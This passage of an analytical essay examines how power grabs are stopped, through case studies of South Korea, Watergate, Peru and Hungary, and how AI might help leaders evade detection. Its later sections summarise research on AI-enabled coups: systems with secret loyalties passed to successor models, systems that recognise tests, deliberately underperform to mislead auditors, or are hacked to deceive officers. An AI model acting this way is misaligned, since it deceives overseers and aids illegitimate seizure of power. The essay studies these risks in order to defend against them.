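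Loyal officers can therefore defeat a coup by speaking up early and publicly. A president who uses the army in a self-coup also depends on expectations. He starts with an advantage because soldiers normally obey him, but he loses it if they come to see his order as plainly illegal.

Most refusal is quieter than a mutiny. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, present a model in which police officers, soldiers and officials choose how hard to work on an illegal order. For each of them, the expected punishment is

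t × s × K

where t is the chance that the ruler later loses power, s is the chance that the new authorities then hold the person accountable, and K is the penalty, which grows with how much the person did. Someone who drags her feet therefore has less to fear from a future court, and may escape the ruler's anger too, because slowness is harder to prove than refusal. South Korean soldiers sent to parliament in December 2024 seem to have behaved in roughly this way.

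The officials' choices depend on one another, because the ruler is less likely to fall when they all work hard for him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 10 per cent chance of falling if the police obey energetically and a 60 per cent chance if they don't, and that half of those who carried out his illegal orders would then be punished. An officer who carries out those orders has a 5 per cent chance of punishment if his colleagues are zealous and a 30 per cent chance if they are reluctant. Each officer may therefore do what he expects the others to do, so either zeal or reluctance can persist. A ruler who expects reluctance may settle for a lawful policy that his staff will carry out properly.

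Dragu and Polborn conclude that a law can restrain a ruler even if he has no respect for it. If everyone in a police force knows that the law forbids torture, each officer can expect the others to hesitate when ordered to torture someone. But the law only has this effect if there is some prospect of punishment for breaking it. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its dictatorship's fall in 1974, while in Argentina and Chile most convictions took more than 20 years. If a leader can pardon his subordinates before he leaves office, they are less likely to be punished, so it is safer for them to obey him.

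### How rulers protect themselves from their own forces

Rulers know that soldiers can remove them. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guarded against coups. They gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. These measures make it hard for officers to learn what others think, and any colleague a plotter approaches might report him.

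De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) examined security forces in 110 countries to see whether rival forces protect leaders from coups. Rival forces made coup attempts more likely to fail, presumably because an armed unit outside the army could resist. They did not make attempts less common, which suggests that lowering the chance of success does not always deter people from trying. Creating a new rival force even raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because officers resented losing money and status to it.

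These measures help a country when they stop generals from overthrowing an elected government, but harm it when they stop soldiers from refusing an elected president's order to close parliament. A guard loyal to the president personally is more likely to carry out such an order. Established democracies rely less on rival forces and more on officers' shared belief that none of them would join a coup. This belief protects the constitution against both generals and presidents, but only as long as officers continue to hold it.

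### When people keep cooperating

All these checks work because a leader needs many people, and they all weaken when those people can't agree that he has crossed a line. Polarisation makes agreement harder because voters put their party first, and also because their party affects what they consider democratic. *Rationalizing Democracy* reports experiments in which right-wing respondents rated undemocratic behaviour by right-wing politicians as at least as democratic as rule-abiding behaviour by left-wing ones. Left-wing respondents were just as biased in the other direction. If half the country sincerely sees the closing of a newspaper as a defence of democracy, the closure can't unite the country in protest.

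Leaders can also avoid giving a signal at all. As Graham and Svolik note, politicians who subvert democracy usually do it in small steps that look legal and that supporters can defend. New voter identification rules, for instance, may prevent fraud or keep opponents from voting. Each step harms only some people, and those who speak up first risk standing alone. For the same reason, a partly rigged election is harder to organise against than a cancelled one, so a leader who moves gradually has an advantage over one who announces a self-coup.

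As the example of the town shows, harsher punishment makes people need more confidence that others will protest before they join, so a government can prevent protests even when everyone opposes it. Surveillance and censorship add to this effect by hiding how many people share that view. But punishment can backfire if everyone sees a popular figure arrested and takes it as a signal to protest.

The last condition is that the people carrying out the orders have something to lose by obeying them. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population and recruits its security forces largely from Sunnis, including many foreigners. When huge crowds demanded reform in 2011, few of the men facing them had relatives among the protesters, and many could expect to lose their positions if the monarchy fell. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to support the king. In Brunei, the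 other exception to the 3.5 per cent rule, British troops put down the 1962 revolt. Both rulers could call on armed men who did not depend on the population's goodwill, and a leader with capable AI systems might one day need even fewer of them.

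## Why were some power grabs stopped in hours and others only after years?

South Korea's parliament voted down President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial-law decree about two and a half hours after he announced it. Hungarians took 16 years to vote out Viktor Orbán, who spent much of that time weakening the checks on his government. The table compares these two cases with Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in the United States, and with the fall of Alberto Fujimori in Peru.

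| | South Korea | Watergate | Peru | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the abuse | October 2024 at the latest | 1971 | 1992 | 2010 |
| Discovery | 3 December 2024, when Yoon announced martial law | June 1972 for the burglary; August 1974 for proof against Nixon | At once for the self-coup of 1992; September 2000 for proof of bribery | Mostly at once |
| Decisive step | Vote of parliament, 4 December 2024 | Resignation, August 1974 | Flight and resignation, November 2000 | Election, April 2026 |
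| Who acted | Legislators, citizens, reluctant soldiers | Reporters, judges, Congress, prosecutors | An unknown leaker, an opposition congressman, a small cable channel | Voters |
| What followed for the leader | Removal from office, life sentence | Pardon | 25-year sentence in 2009 | Loss of office; no criminal case by October 2026 |

### South Korea

Yoon announced martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, claiming the opposition contained "anti-state forces". Soldiers landed at parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, while citizens, legislators and staff barricaded the entrances on live television, as Regan, Seo and Bae (2026) reported in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence for leading*. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of parliament demand it. At about one in the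 morning, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end it. Yoon complied within six hours of his announcement.

The soldiers could probably have prevented the vote if they had tried harder. An officer responsible for Seoul's airspace held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because he didn't know what they were for. Another officer told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to parliament. The special forces' commander testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to have the members dragged out, but Yoon denied it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said that parliament could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

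Yoon was also in a weak position. His approval rating was around 20 per cent, the opposition had a majority in parliament, and he had tried to have the leader of his own party arrested. Eighteen of the 190 votes came from that party. But days later, on 7 December, nearly all of its members walked out of the first impeachment vote, which failed as a result. Parliament suspended Yoon in a second vote a week later.

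Punishing Yoon took much longer than stopping him. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection 443 days after the declaration, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). The judges called sending soldiers to parliament the core of the case. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in the first of his cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The defence minister received 30 years and the national police chief 12, while two other officers were acquitted for lack of evidence, as Koo reported in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection in Martial Law*. The subordinates' sentences may do more to deter the next attempt than Yoon's own, because any future president who tries the same thing will need officers willing to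 take the same risk.

Yoon's conduct suggests that a leader can discount such examples. In 1996, judges in the same courtroom had sentenced Chun Doo-hwan, a former military ruler, to death for insurrection. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and the president pardoned him a year later.

No one stopped the preparations either. An appeal court found that Yoon had sent drones into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The operation took place around October 2024, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Opposition legislators had warned since August that the government was planning martial law. The government denied it, but the warnings may have helped legislators react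 so quickly on the night it was declared.

### Watergate

In June 1972 a night watchman in Washington noticed tape over some door locks, and police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. People working for Nixon's re-election campaign had planned the burglary. Some of them had also broken into a psychiatrist's office in 1971 for a secret White House unit, hoping to discredit a patient who had leaked documents about the Vietnam War. Within a week of the Watergate arrests, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to limit its investigation, and the best evidence that he did so was a tape recording he kept.

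Investigators took 26 months to get from the burglars to the president, partly because each depended on what others had found. Reporters at the *Washington Post*, helped by a senior FBI official, traced the burglars' money to Nixon's campaign. Few voters seemed to care, and Nixon won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972. In March 1973 one of the burglars, facing a long sentence, told the judge that witnesses had lied at the trial. A Senate committee began public hearings in May, and in July a former aide told it that Nixon recorded his conversations.

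A special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, then demanded the tapes. Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. This caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept another prosecutor, who took the case to the Supreme Court. In July 1974 the court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. Republicans in Congress abandoned him when they learned what was on the tapes, and he resigned in August.

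Nixon's opponents had time to do this because he could not remove most of them. Democrats controlled Congress, the judges had life tenure, and dismissing one prosecutor did not end the case. They were also lucky to have the recordings. Without them, it would have been largely Nixon's word against that of his former lawyer, who had accused him before the Senate committee. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him a month after the resignation, though several of Nixon's closest aides went to prison.

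### Peru and the price of each check

In April 1992 Fujimori closed Peru's Congress and suspended the constitution. Everyone knew at once, as in South Korea, but nobody forced him to back down. He was fighting a brutal Maoist insurgency, polls put support for his self-coup at around 80 per cent, and the army backed him. A public signal unites citizens against a leader only if enough of them object to what he has done.

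Fujimori soon restored elections, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed many of the people who were supposed to check the government. Montesinos demanded receipts and secretly filmed the handovers, so that he could threaten anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records for 1998 to 2000 to compare how much he paid to overcome each check on the government.

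| Whom he bribed | Usual payment per month | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 more votes for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000, a rough guess | A majority on each important court |
| Television channels | Up to $1.5 million | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the check the regime feared most. Judges and opposition politicians mattered less, in their view, because they could do little unless the public heard about what they found. They put this in terms of the value to Montesinos of controlling the media, the judges or both, written V(M, J), where each letter is 1 if he has control and 0 if he doesn't. Their claim is that

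V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling television helped him even without control of the judges, though controlling both helped him more. Controlling the judges did not help him if television stations were free to expose him.

The prices support only part of this claim. A bribe must be large enough for the recipient to accept, but no larger than what it buys is worth to the payer. The channels must therefore have been worth at least $3 million a month to Montesinos, but the low price of judges doesn't show that they were worth little. McMillan and Zoido point out that judges and politicians had little bargaining power, whereas any popular channel that held out could do him great harm. Montesinos could choose among many politicians and judges, and he bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, five of them as informants. Almost three-quarters of judges held provisional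 posts, so the government could dismiss them. Judges on the National Elections Board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitutional limit, and may have been worth many times the $10,000 or so a month that they cost.

Montesinos's treatment of an owner who refused him is better evidence of his fear. Baruch Ivcher later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. When his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service, the government stripped him of his citizenship, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. This led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

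The prices also show that Montesinos misjudged Channel N, a cable outlet he left unbribed, perhaps because it had only tens of thousands of viewers or because its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman released a video of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides. It is still unclear who took it from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and the bribed channels eventually broadcast it too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax in November. Peruvians had long suspected corruption, but the regime fell about ten weeks after they saw proof. Chile extradited Fujimori in 2007, and a Peruvian court later sentenced him to 25 years for killings and kidnappings.

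### Hungary

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with about 53 per cent of the vote, which gave it more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. In 2011 it rushed a new constitution through parliament without public consultation (Ciesnik, *Hungarys main task*). Much of what followed was lawful because the party could rewrite the rules before acting.

Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior ones. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that this was age discrimination, but by then the government had filled most of the important posts. A new electoral law favoured the largest party, so Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote. In 2018 owners friendly to Fidesz donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. Supporters could defend each step as a normal reform, often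 by pointing to a similar rule in another democracy, and no single step gave Hungarians an obvious moment to surround parliament in protest.

Outsiders noticed Hungary's power grab early but responded slowly. The EU began withholding billions in funding in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026). The European Parliament declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a democracy.

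The breakthrough began with a scandal that people could understand without knowing constitutional law. In 2024 the public learned that the president, an Orbán ally, had pardoned an accomplice in a child sexual abuse case. She resigned, and Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider and the former husband of the justice minister who had approved the pardon, publicly broke with the party. His new party, Tisza, united most of the opposition vote. In April 2026 it won 53 per cent of the vote, which translated into 141 of the 199 seats under rules that Orbán had designed to magnify his own victories. Those seats were enough to change the constitution.

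Magyar's election win did not undo Orbán's 16 years of appointments and contracts. *Operation Fegefeuer* (Tschinderle, 2026) reports that many of Orbán's protégés were still in place in June. Magyar warned that wealthy Orbán allies were moving assets abroad. His government set up an office with investigative and prosecutorial powers to recover public money, and in October police arrested the former central bank governor on suspicion of fraud. No higher-ranking official, including Orbán, had faced criminal proceedings by then.

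Magyar's party has also proposed limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, which would bar Orbán from returning and eventually apply to Magyar too, according to WTOP News' *Hungary's Magyar vows to probe alleged misconduct by Orbán's government* (2026). Hungarians have good reasons to want accountability, but prosecutions may give similar leaders elsewhere more reason to rig their next election.

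### How often do democracies recover?

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, studied democracies around the world from 1900 to 2019. They counted an episode of backsliding when a country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total. A democracy that was not already backsliding had only about a 2 per cent chance of starting to backslide in a given year. But democracy survived only 19 of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019.

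Countries where courts constrained the government were less likely to start backsliding and more likely to remain democracies if they did. The same was true of countries with longer experience of democracy. Richer countries were less likely to start backsliding, but no more likely to remain democracies once it had begun. Constraints from the legislature made no significant difference at either stage.

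This last result seems to conflict with South Korea and Watergate, where legislators were crucial, but in both cases the president's opponents controlled the legislature. By contrast, Orbán had a two-thirds majority, and Montesinos bought the votes he lacked. If leaders who set out to weaken democracy usually have the legislature on their side, its formal powers will do little to stop them on average, even though a hostile majority can be decisive.

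The result for courts is also hard to interpret. The measure of judicial constraints includes whether the government obeys court rulings, and a government that obeys them may be less determined to stay in power. Boese and colleagues reduce this problem by using the previous year's score, but they do not claim to show cause and effect.

Newer counts are no more encouraging about whether democracies survive, but they show that many return after breaking down. V-Dem, the Gothenburg research institute that produces these scores, reported in January 2025 that democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome. Democracy came back after 54 per cent of breakdowns since 1994, which the institute calls a U-turn. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a U-turn as a decline closely followed by, and linked to, a return towards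 democracy.

Successful reversals usually began within four to six years, or about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, V-Dem found no country that had regained its earlier level of democracy after more than a decade of decline. Ten years is therefore a rough estimate of how long gradual backsliding takes to consolidate. Hungary's voters removed Orbán well after that, so the limit isn't absolute, but it is too early to know whether Hungary will fully recover.

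Even a recovery may not last. V-Dem's 2025 brief listed the United States among the democracies that had recently survived backsliding, and Zambia among those that had bounced back. A year later, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used Zambia to illustrate how fragile such recoveries can be, and found that legislative constraints on the US president had lost a third of their value in 2025. Worldwide, it counted 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

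### The power grabs nobody sees

All four leaders in the table lost power, so we can't tell from these cases how often power grabs fail. The cross-national data are better for this because they include leaders who succeeded openly. But they still miss leaders whose abuses stayed secret, if experts had no reason to lower the country's score.

Missing cases also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose ten governments start bribing judges in the same year. Within five years, reporters expose four of them, on average one year after the bribery began. Anyone who studies only the known cases will conclude that discovery takes about a year, although the other six schemes are still hidden after five. This problem is severe in the Peruvian records. Researchers can read Montesinos's receipts only because his regime collapsed, and a more successful briber might have paid quite different prices.

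Some successes of oversight also go unseen. If a president asks his generals about martial law and drops the idea when they hesitate, the case will probably never appear in a dataset. Counting such cases would make the checks look stronger. But datasets also leave out undiscovered abuses, which would make the checks look weaker, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Comparing only countries that backslid could make courts look less useful than they are. If strong courts prevent most backsliding, the countries that backslide despite them may have unusually determined leaders. Boese and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the chances of backsliding and of surviving it, allowing for unmeasured causes that the two might share. They found almost no correlation between those unmeasured causes (−0.03), so this bias may be small, but the estimate rests on only 352 country-years of backsliding.

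### What makes a fast response possible?

South Korea's parliament could end martial law by a simple majority of its members, without proving that the president had committed a crime. Removing Nixon would have taken two-thirds of the Senate, so his opponents needed evidence strong enough to convince members of his own party, and collecting it took two years. A rule that lets legislators suspend an emergency measure first and investigate afterwards avoids most of that delay. It also lets a hostile majority block a justified emergency declaration, but the president can usually issue it again if the majority was wrong.

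People also have to be able to use such a power while the power grab is happening. The speaker of South Korea's parliament had to climb a fence to get in, and the vote to lift martial law needed at least 151 members. A better-prepared president could have detained enough members to block the vote before he declared martial law. Parliament has since passed a law barring soldiers and police from its grounds during martial law without the speaker's permission, but this helps only if the soldiers obey it. A rule that lets members meet elsewhere or vote remotely might be harder to defeat, if the leader can't cut their communications.

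When the abuse is secret, speed depends more on whether any media outlet or investigator remains outside the leader's control. Montesinos controlled nearly every large broadcaster, but one small channel was enough to expose him once it had a convincing video. Disabling one check also helps a leader less when there are several independent ones, as Nixon discovered when he had Cox dismissed. In Hungary, most of the facts were public, and the delay came from opponents taking years to unite behind one challenger.

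If parliaments and soldiers get better at stopping self-coups like Yoon's, some leaders will presumably give up, but others may switch to gradual methods. Gradual methods leave more time to remove a leader, but V-Dem's figures suggest that most democracies facing them break down before the leader is removed.

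## How could AI help a leader avoid being caught or stopped?

Yoon, Nixon and Fujimori lost power partly because people they depended on slowed them down or exposed them. Yoon's soldiers dawdled, Nixon's aides testified, and someone took a video from the office of Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence chief. A leader with capable AI systems might need fewer such people, watch the rest more closely, win over more of the public, and finish before anyone could react. The table shows how each of these advantages would change the illustrative timing model of a power grab.

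| What AI might do | Change in the timing model | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace accomplices and staff | Lower detection rate, longer response time | Mostly forecast, though Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI |
| Track and suppress opponents | Longer response time | Observed in China, in data from 2014 to 2020 |
| Persuade or overload the public | Longer response time | Persuasion observed in experiments; control of a whole public is a forecast |
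| Speed up the power grab itself | Shorter consolidation time | Forecast |

Modest changes in these quantities can greatly reduce the chance of stopping a power grab. With a detection rate of 0.1 a month, a response time of 6 months and a consolidation time of 12 months, the chance is 45 per cent. It falls to 26 per cent if the detection rate halves, the response takes three months longer, or consolidation takes three months less. If all three happen, the chance is zero, because the response then takes as long as consolidation.

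### Fewer people who could refuse or report

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that used to need many people. The fullest account of how one might happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers hypothetical AI systems much more capable than any available in April 2025. These systems outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers. The paper's main concerns are singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

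An AI system has singular loyalty if its developers built it to obey one leader or small group above the law and the institution it works for. Human staff are seldom this loyal. A president has to win and keep the loyalty of soldiers and officials, and any of them may hesitate over an illegal order because they fear a later government will punish them. An AI system can't lose a pension or go to prison, so it would refuse such an order only if its developers had trained it to.

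Military AI will face a lot of scrutiny, and many people will insist that it follow the law, so Forethought does not expect armies to knowingly choose systems that would obey illegal orders. Armies could still end up with them through ambiguity and haste. In one scenario, a government facing a foreign threat buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order.

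A leader can also give a respectable reason for demanding obedience from AI systems, since heads of state are often the lawful commanders of their armed forces. It is hard to specify how an AI system should act in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Commanders would find a system useless if it refused orders whenever the law was unclear, but one that always gave the president the benefit of the doubt would help carry out a self-coup.

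The leader would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. AI systems could also replace civilian staff, including those whose job is to check the government. If an electoral commission were run by software that the president controlled, there would be no clerks to refuse an order to change the count.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner, such as the army or ministry that bought it, but covertly serves another actor's interests. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create such a system. Developers use their own AI systems inside the company ("internal deployment"), and those systems may eventually do most of the work of building the next generation. If they obeyed only the chief executive, he could have them pass a hidden loyalty on to their successors,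 and eventually to military products, without telling any employees.

A well-hidden loyalty would be hard to detect. Testers can only observe how a system behaves in the situations they think of, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well. Outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they are examining, or no access to the system's inner workings and training data. Even if an army tests a system thoroughly before buying it, the tests may come too late if the AI systems that designed it and prepared it for testing already had the hidden loyalty.

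Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought does not claim that concealment will necessarily outpace them. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in April 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. There are no publicly known cases of secret loyalties in military or government AI systems, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful one would stay hidden.

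Exclusive access to the most capable AI would help a plotter even if no army or ministry used AI. A small group could use it to plan strategy, break into military networks or design weapons without hiring people who might expose the plot. Forethought expects access to narrow as rising costs force companies to stop competing, and perhaps as governments merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Safety rules may keep dangerous capabilities from the public and most of a project's staff, but a chief executive or president could demand an exemption. Automating research would also leave fewer human researchers to notice unusual work.

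A leak is unlikely with so few people involved. In Grimes's model, a plot with five insiders has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being exposed in a year, even at his highest estimate of how often people talk. But overseers can discover a plot in other ways, because data centres use conspicuous amounts of electricity, weapons need parts, and payments leave records. The detection rate would fall, but probably not to zero.

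The three dangers could reinforce one another. An executive could use openly obedient systems to build secretly loyal ones, and a secretly loyal system could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate how capable his AI is. Each step seems possible, but the full sequence requires several to succeed in turn, and nobody has good evidence of how likely that is.

### Surveillance and repression

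The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress opposition comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts. It identifies the contracts that went to the country's 7,837 makers of facial-recognition AI. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

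Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues solve the problem with the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They used 18 weather variables to predict unrest, then tested whether favourable weather produced less of it where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

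unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

where "AI" is the stock the police had bought by the previous quarter and "weather" measures how favourable conditions were for unrest. If AI suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative.

β₂ came out at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of favourable weather by a quarter. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, which suggests that being filmed deters people less than being identified.

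AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect on unrest, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run prefectures buying more technology and having less unrest. The main estimate is only borderline significant, though it becomes firmer when Beraja and colleagues control for population. Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so something else the police did around the same time could explain part of the result.

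The study also provides little evidence about how a government would cope with a mass movement. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. All of them were local, and the government already controlled the courts and much of the press. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China's government is stable.

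Facial recognition probably helps a leader by making it riskier to join a protest that might fail. In the earlier example of a mayor who cancels an election, each person stood to lose 4 units if the march failed, so they had to be 80 per cent sure of success before joining. Suppose the punishment is 20 units but the police can identify only one marcher in five, which makes the expected loss 4. If cameras let them identify everyone, the expected loss rises to 20, and each person has to be 95 per cent sure. Protests then start later or not at all, which lengthens the response time.

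The Chinese data also include an early, mild case of a government needing fewer people. A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Patrol officers can choose to ignore what they see or let a crowd through, a discretion that face-matching software lacks unless someone builds it in.

These purchases helped improve the technology, too. Within two years of their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software than they otherwise would have, including programs for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments may therefore be able to buy tools of repression that China's police paid to develop.

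AI could also make it easier to harass opponents in ways that look lawful. Forethought notes that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. A president who wanted to audit every opposition donor would need thousands of tax inspectors, some of whom would object. AI systems might do the audits cheaply and find real but trivial errors in most of the accounts. Each case could be legally sound, so a judge would have to look at the choice of targets to find the abuse.

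### Persuasion and information overload

Leaders have less to fear from the public if they can convince it that an abuse is justified, as most Peruvians believed when Fujimori closed Congress. AI systems may make the public easier to convince, because they can now change people's minds in written conversation better than human experts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Most of these persuaders could win cash prizes of up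 to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

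During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

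In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. AI can therefore influence what people do as well as what they think, at least when the action costs them less than a pound.

Most of the effect later wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision that participants made about four and a half months after the original experiment. A government that wanted lasting support would have to keep persuading people. The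 decay would matter much less to a leader who needed support for only a few weeks, such as to win a referendum on extending his term.

None of this amounts to control of the public. The participants were paid volunteers who gave the conversation their attention for about 14 minutes, and no opponent was there to argue back. A leader would first have to get the attention of millions of busy people. Persuasion also doesn't stop people from seeing contrary evidence, which is why Montesinos paid so much for control of television.

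A government could come closer to controlling public opinion if most people got their information from a few AI systems and the government decided what those systems argued for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could gain influence in the same way, even if every customer had equal access. But cheap AI persuasion could also help poorly funded opposition groups, which have never been able to afford professional campaigners.

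AI could also hide an abuse without persuading anyone, by producing more material than people can check. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to work out what matters. Oversight institutions could have the same problem. For example, if someone used AI to submit 50,000 plausible false complaints to the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, its small staff might never get to the genuine ones. The experiments did not test anything like this.

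Coup plotters most need to convince other military officers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and have it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. This could be more convincing than a broadcast from a seized radio station, because the officers may already trust their adviser.

### Plans that outrun the calendar

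Forethought expects advanced AI systems to think fast enough to do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. A company or government could also run millions of copies at once. If a power grab depends mainly on planning, writing software and finding weaknesses in others' systems, the time needed to consolidate power could shrink from years to months or less.

Most oversight institutions could not speed up to match. Voters usually have to wait for the next election, and Rebecca Slaughter's case and Christopher Fox's investigations all took more than a year. South Korea's parliament was much faster, but only because Yoon had announced martial law on television, so legislators knew what they had to vote down.

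AI is likely to speed up sudden seizures of power the most, and these already leave overseers the least time to respond. A coup or self-coup has fewer steps that must wait for elections or retirements than a gradual takeover does. Orbán, for example, had to win elections, pass laws and fill posts as judges retired. With AI, his lawyers could have drafted the laws in an afternoon, but he would still have needed most of the years he took.

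### Losing leverage without a plot

Citizens could also lose influence over the government without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because people vote, but also because states need people. Governments depend on taxes from their citizens' work, on police officers and soldiers who may refuse orders and whose families live among the public, and on officials and judges who use their own judgement when they apply the law.

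AI could weaken all of these ties, even if progress is steady and no AI system or politician seeks extra power. If AI systems do most work, governments will collect most of their revenue from the companies that own them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, where rulers who don't depend on taxpayers tend to be less responsive to them. If security forces were automated, citizens would have fewer chances to appeal to the consciences of soldiers and police. Laws written and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for most people to use.

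Each decision to automate could be reasonable. A ministry might automate its offices to save money, and an army might automate because its rivals do. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI for advice on what to do and what the law allows, and they have less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. Companies that profit from automation can use their profits to lobby against limits on it.

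The timing model doesn't apply here because there is no plotter to discover and no start date from which to measure consolidation. There may also be no abuse of power for overseers to find, since everyone can stay within the rules. But a later leader who does want to abuse his power would take over a state that already needs few people's cooperation, so he would not have to spend time replacing the people it once relied on.

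The strength of this argument depends on whether oil states are a good comparison. Governments with income besides taxes don't always stop listening to voters. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Citizens could also use their votes to secure a share of the profits from AI before they lose their economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because growing corporate wealth would influence politics and culture at the same time.

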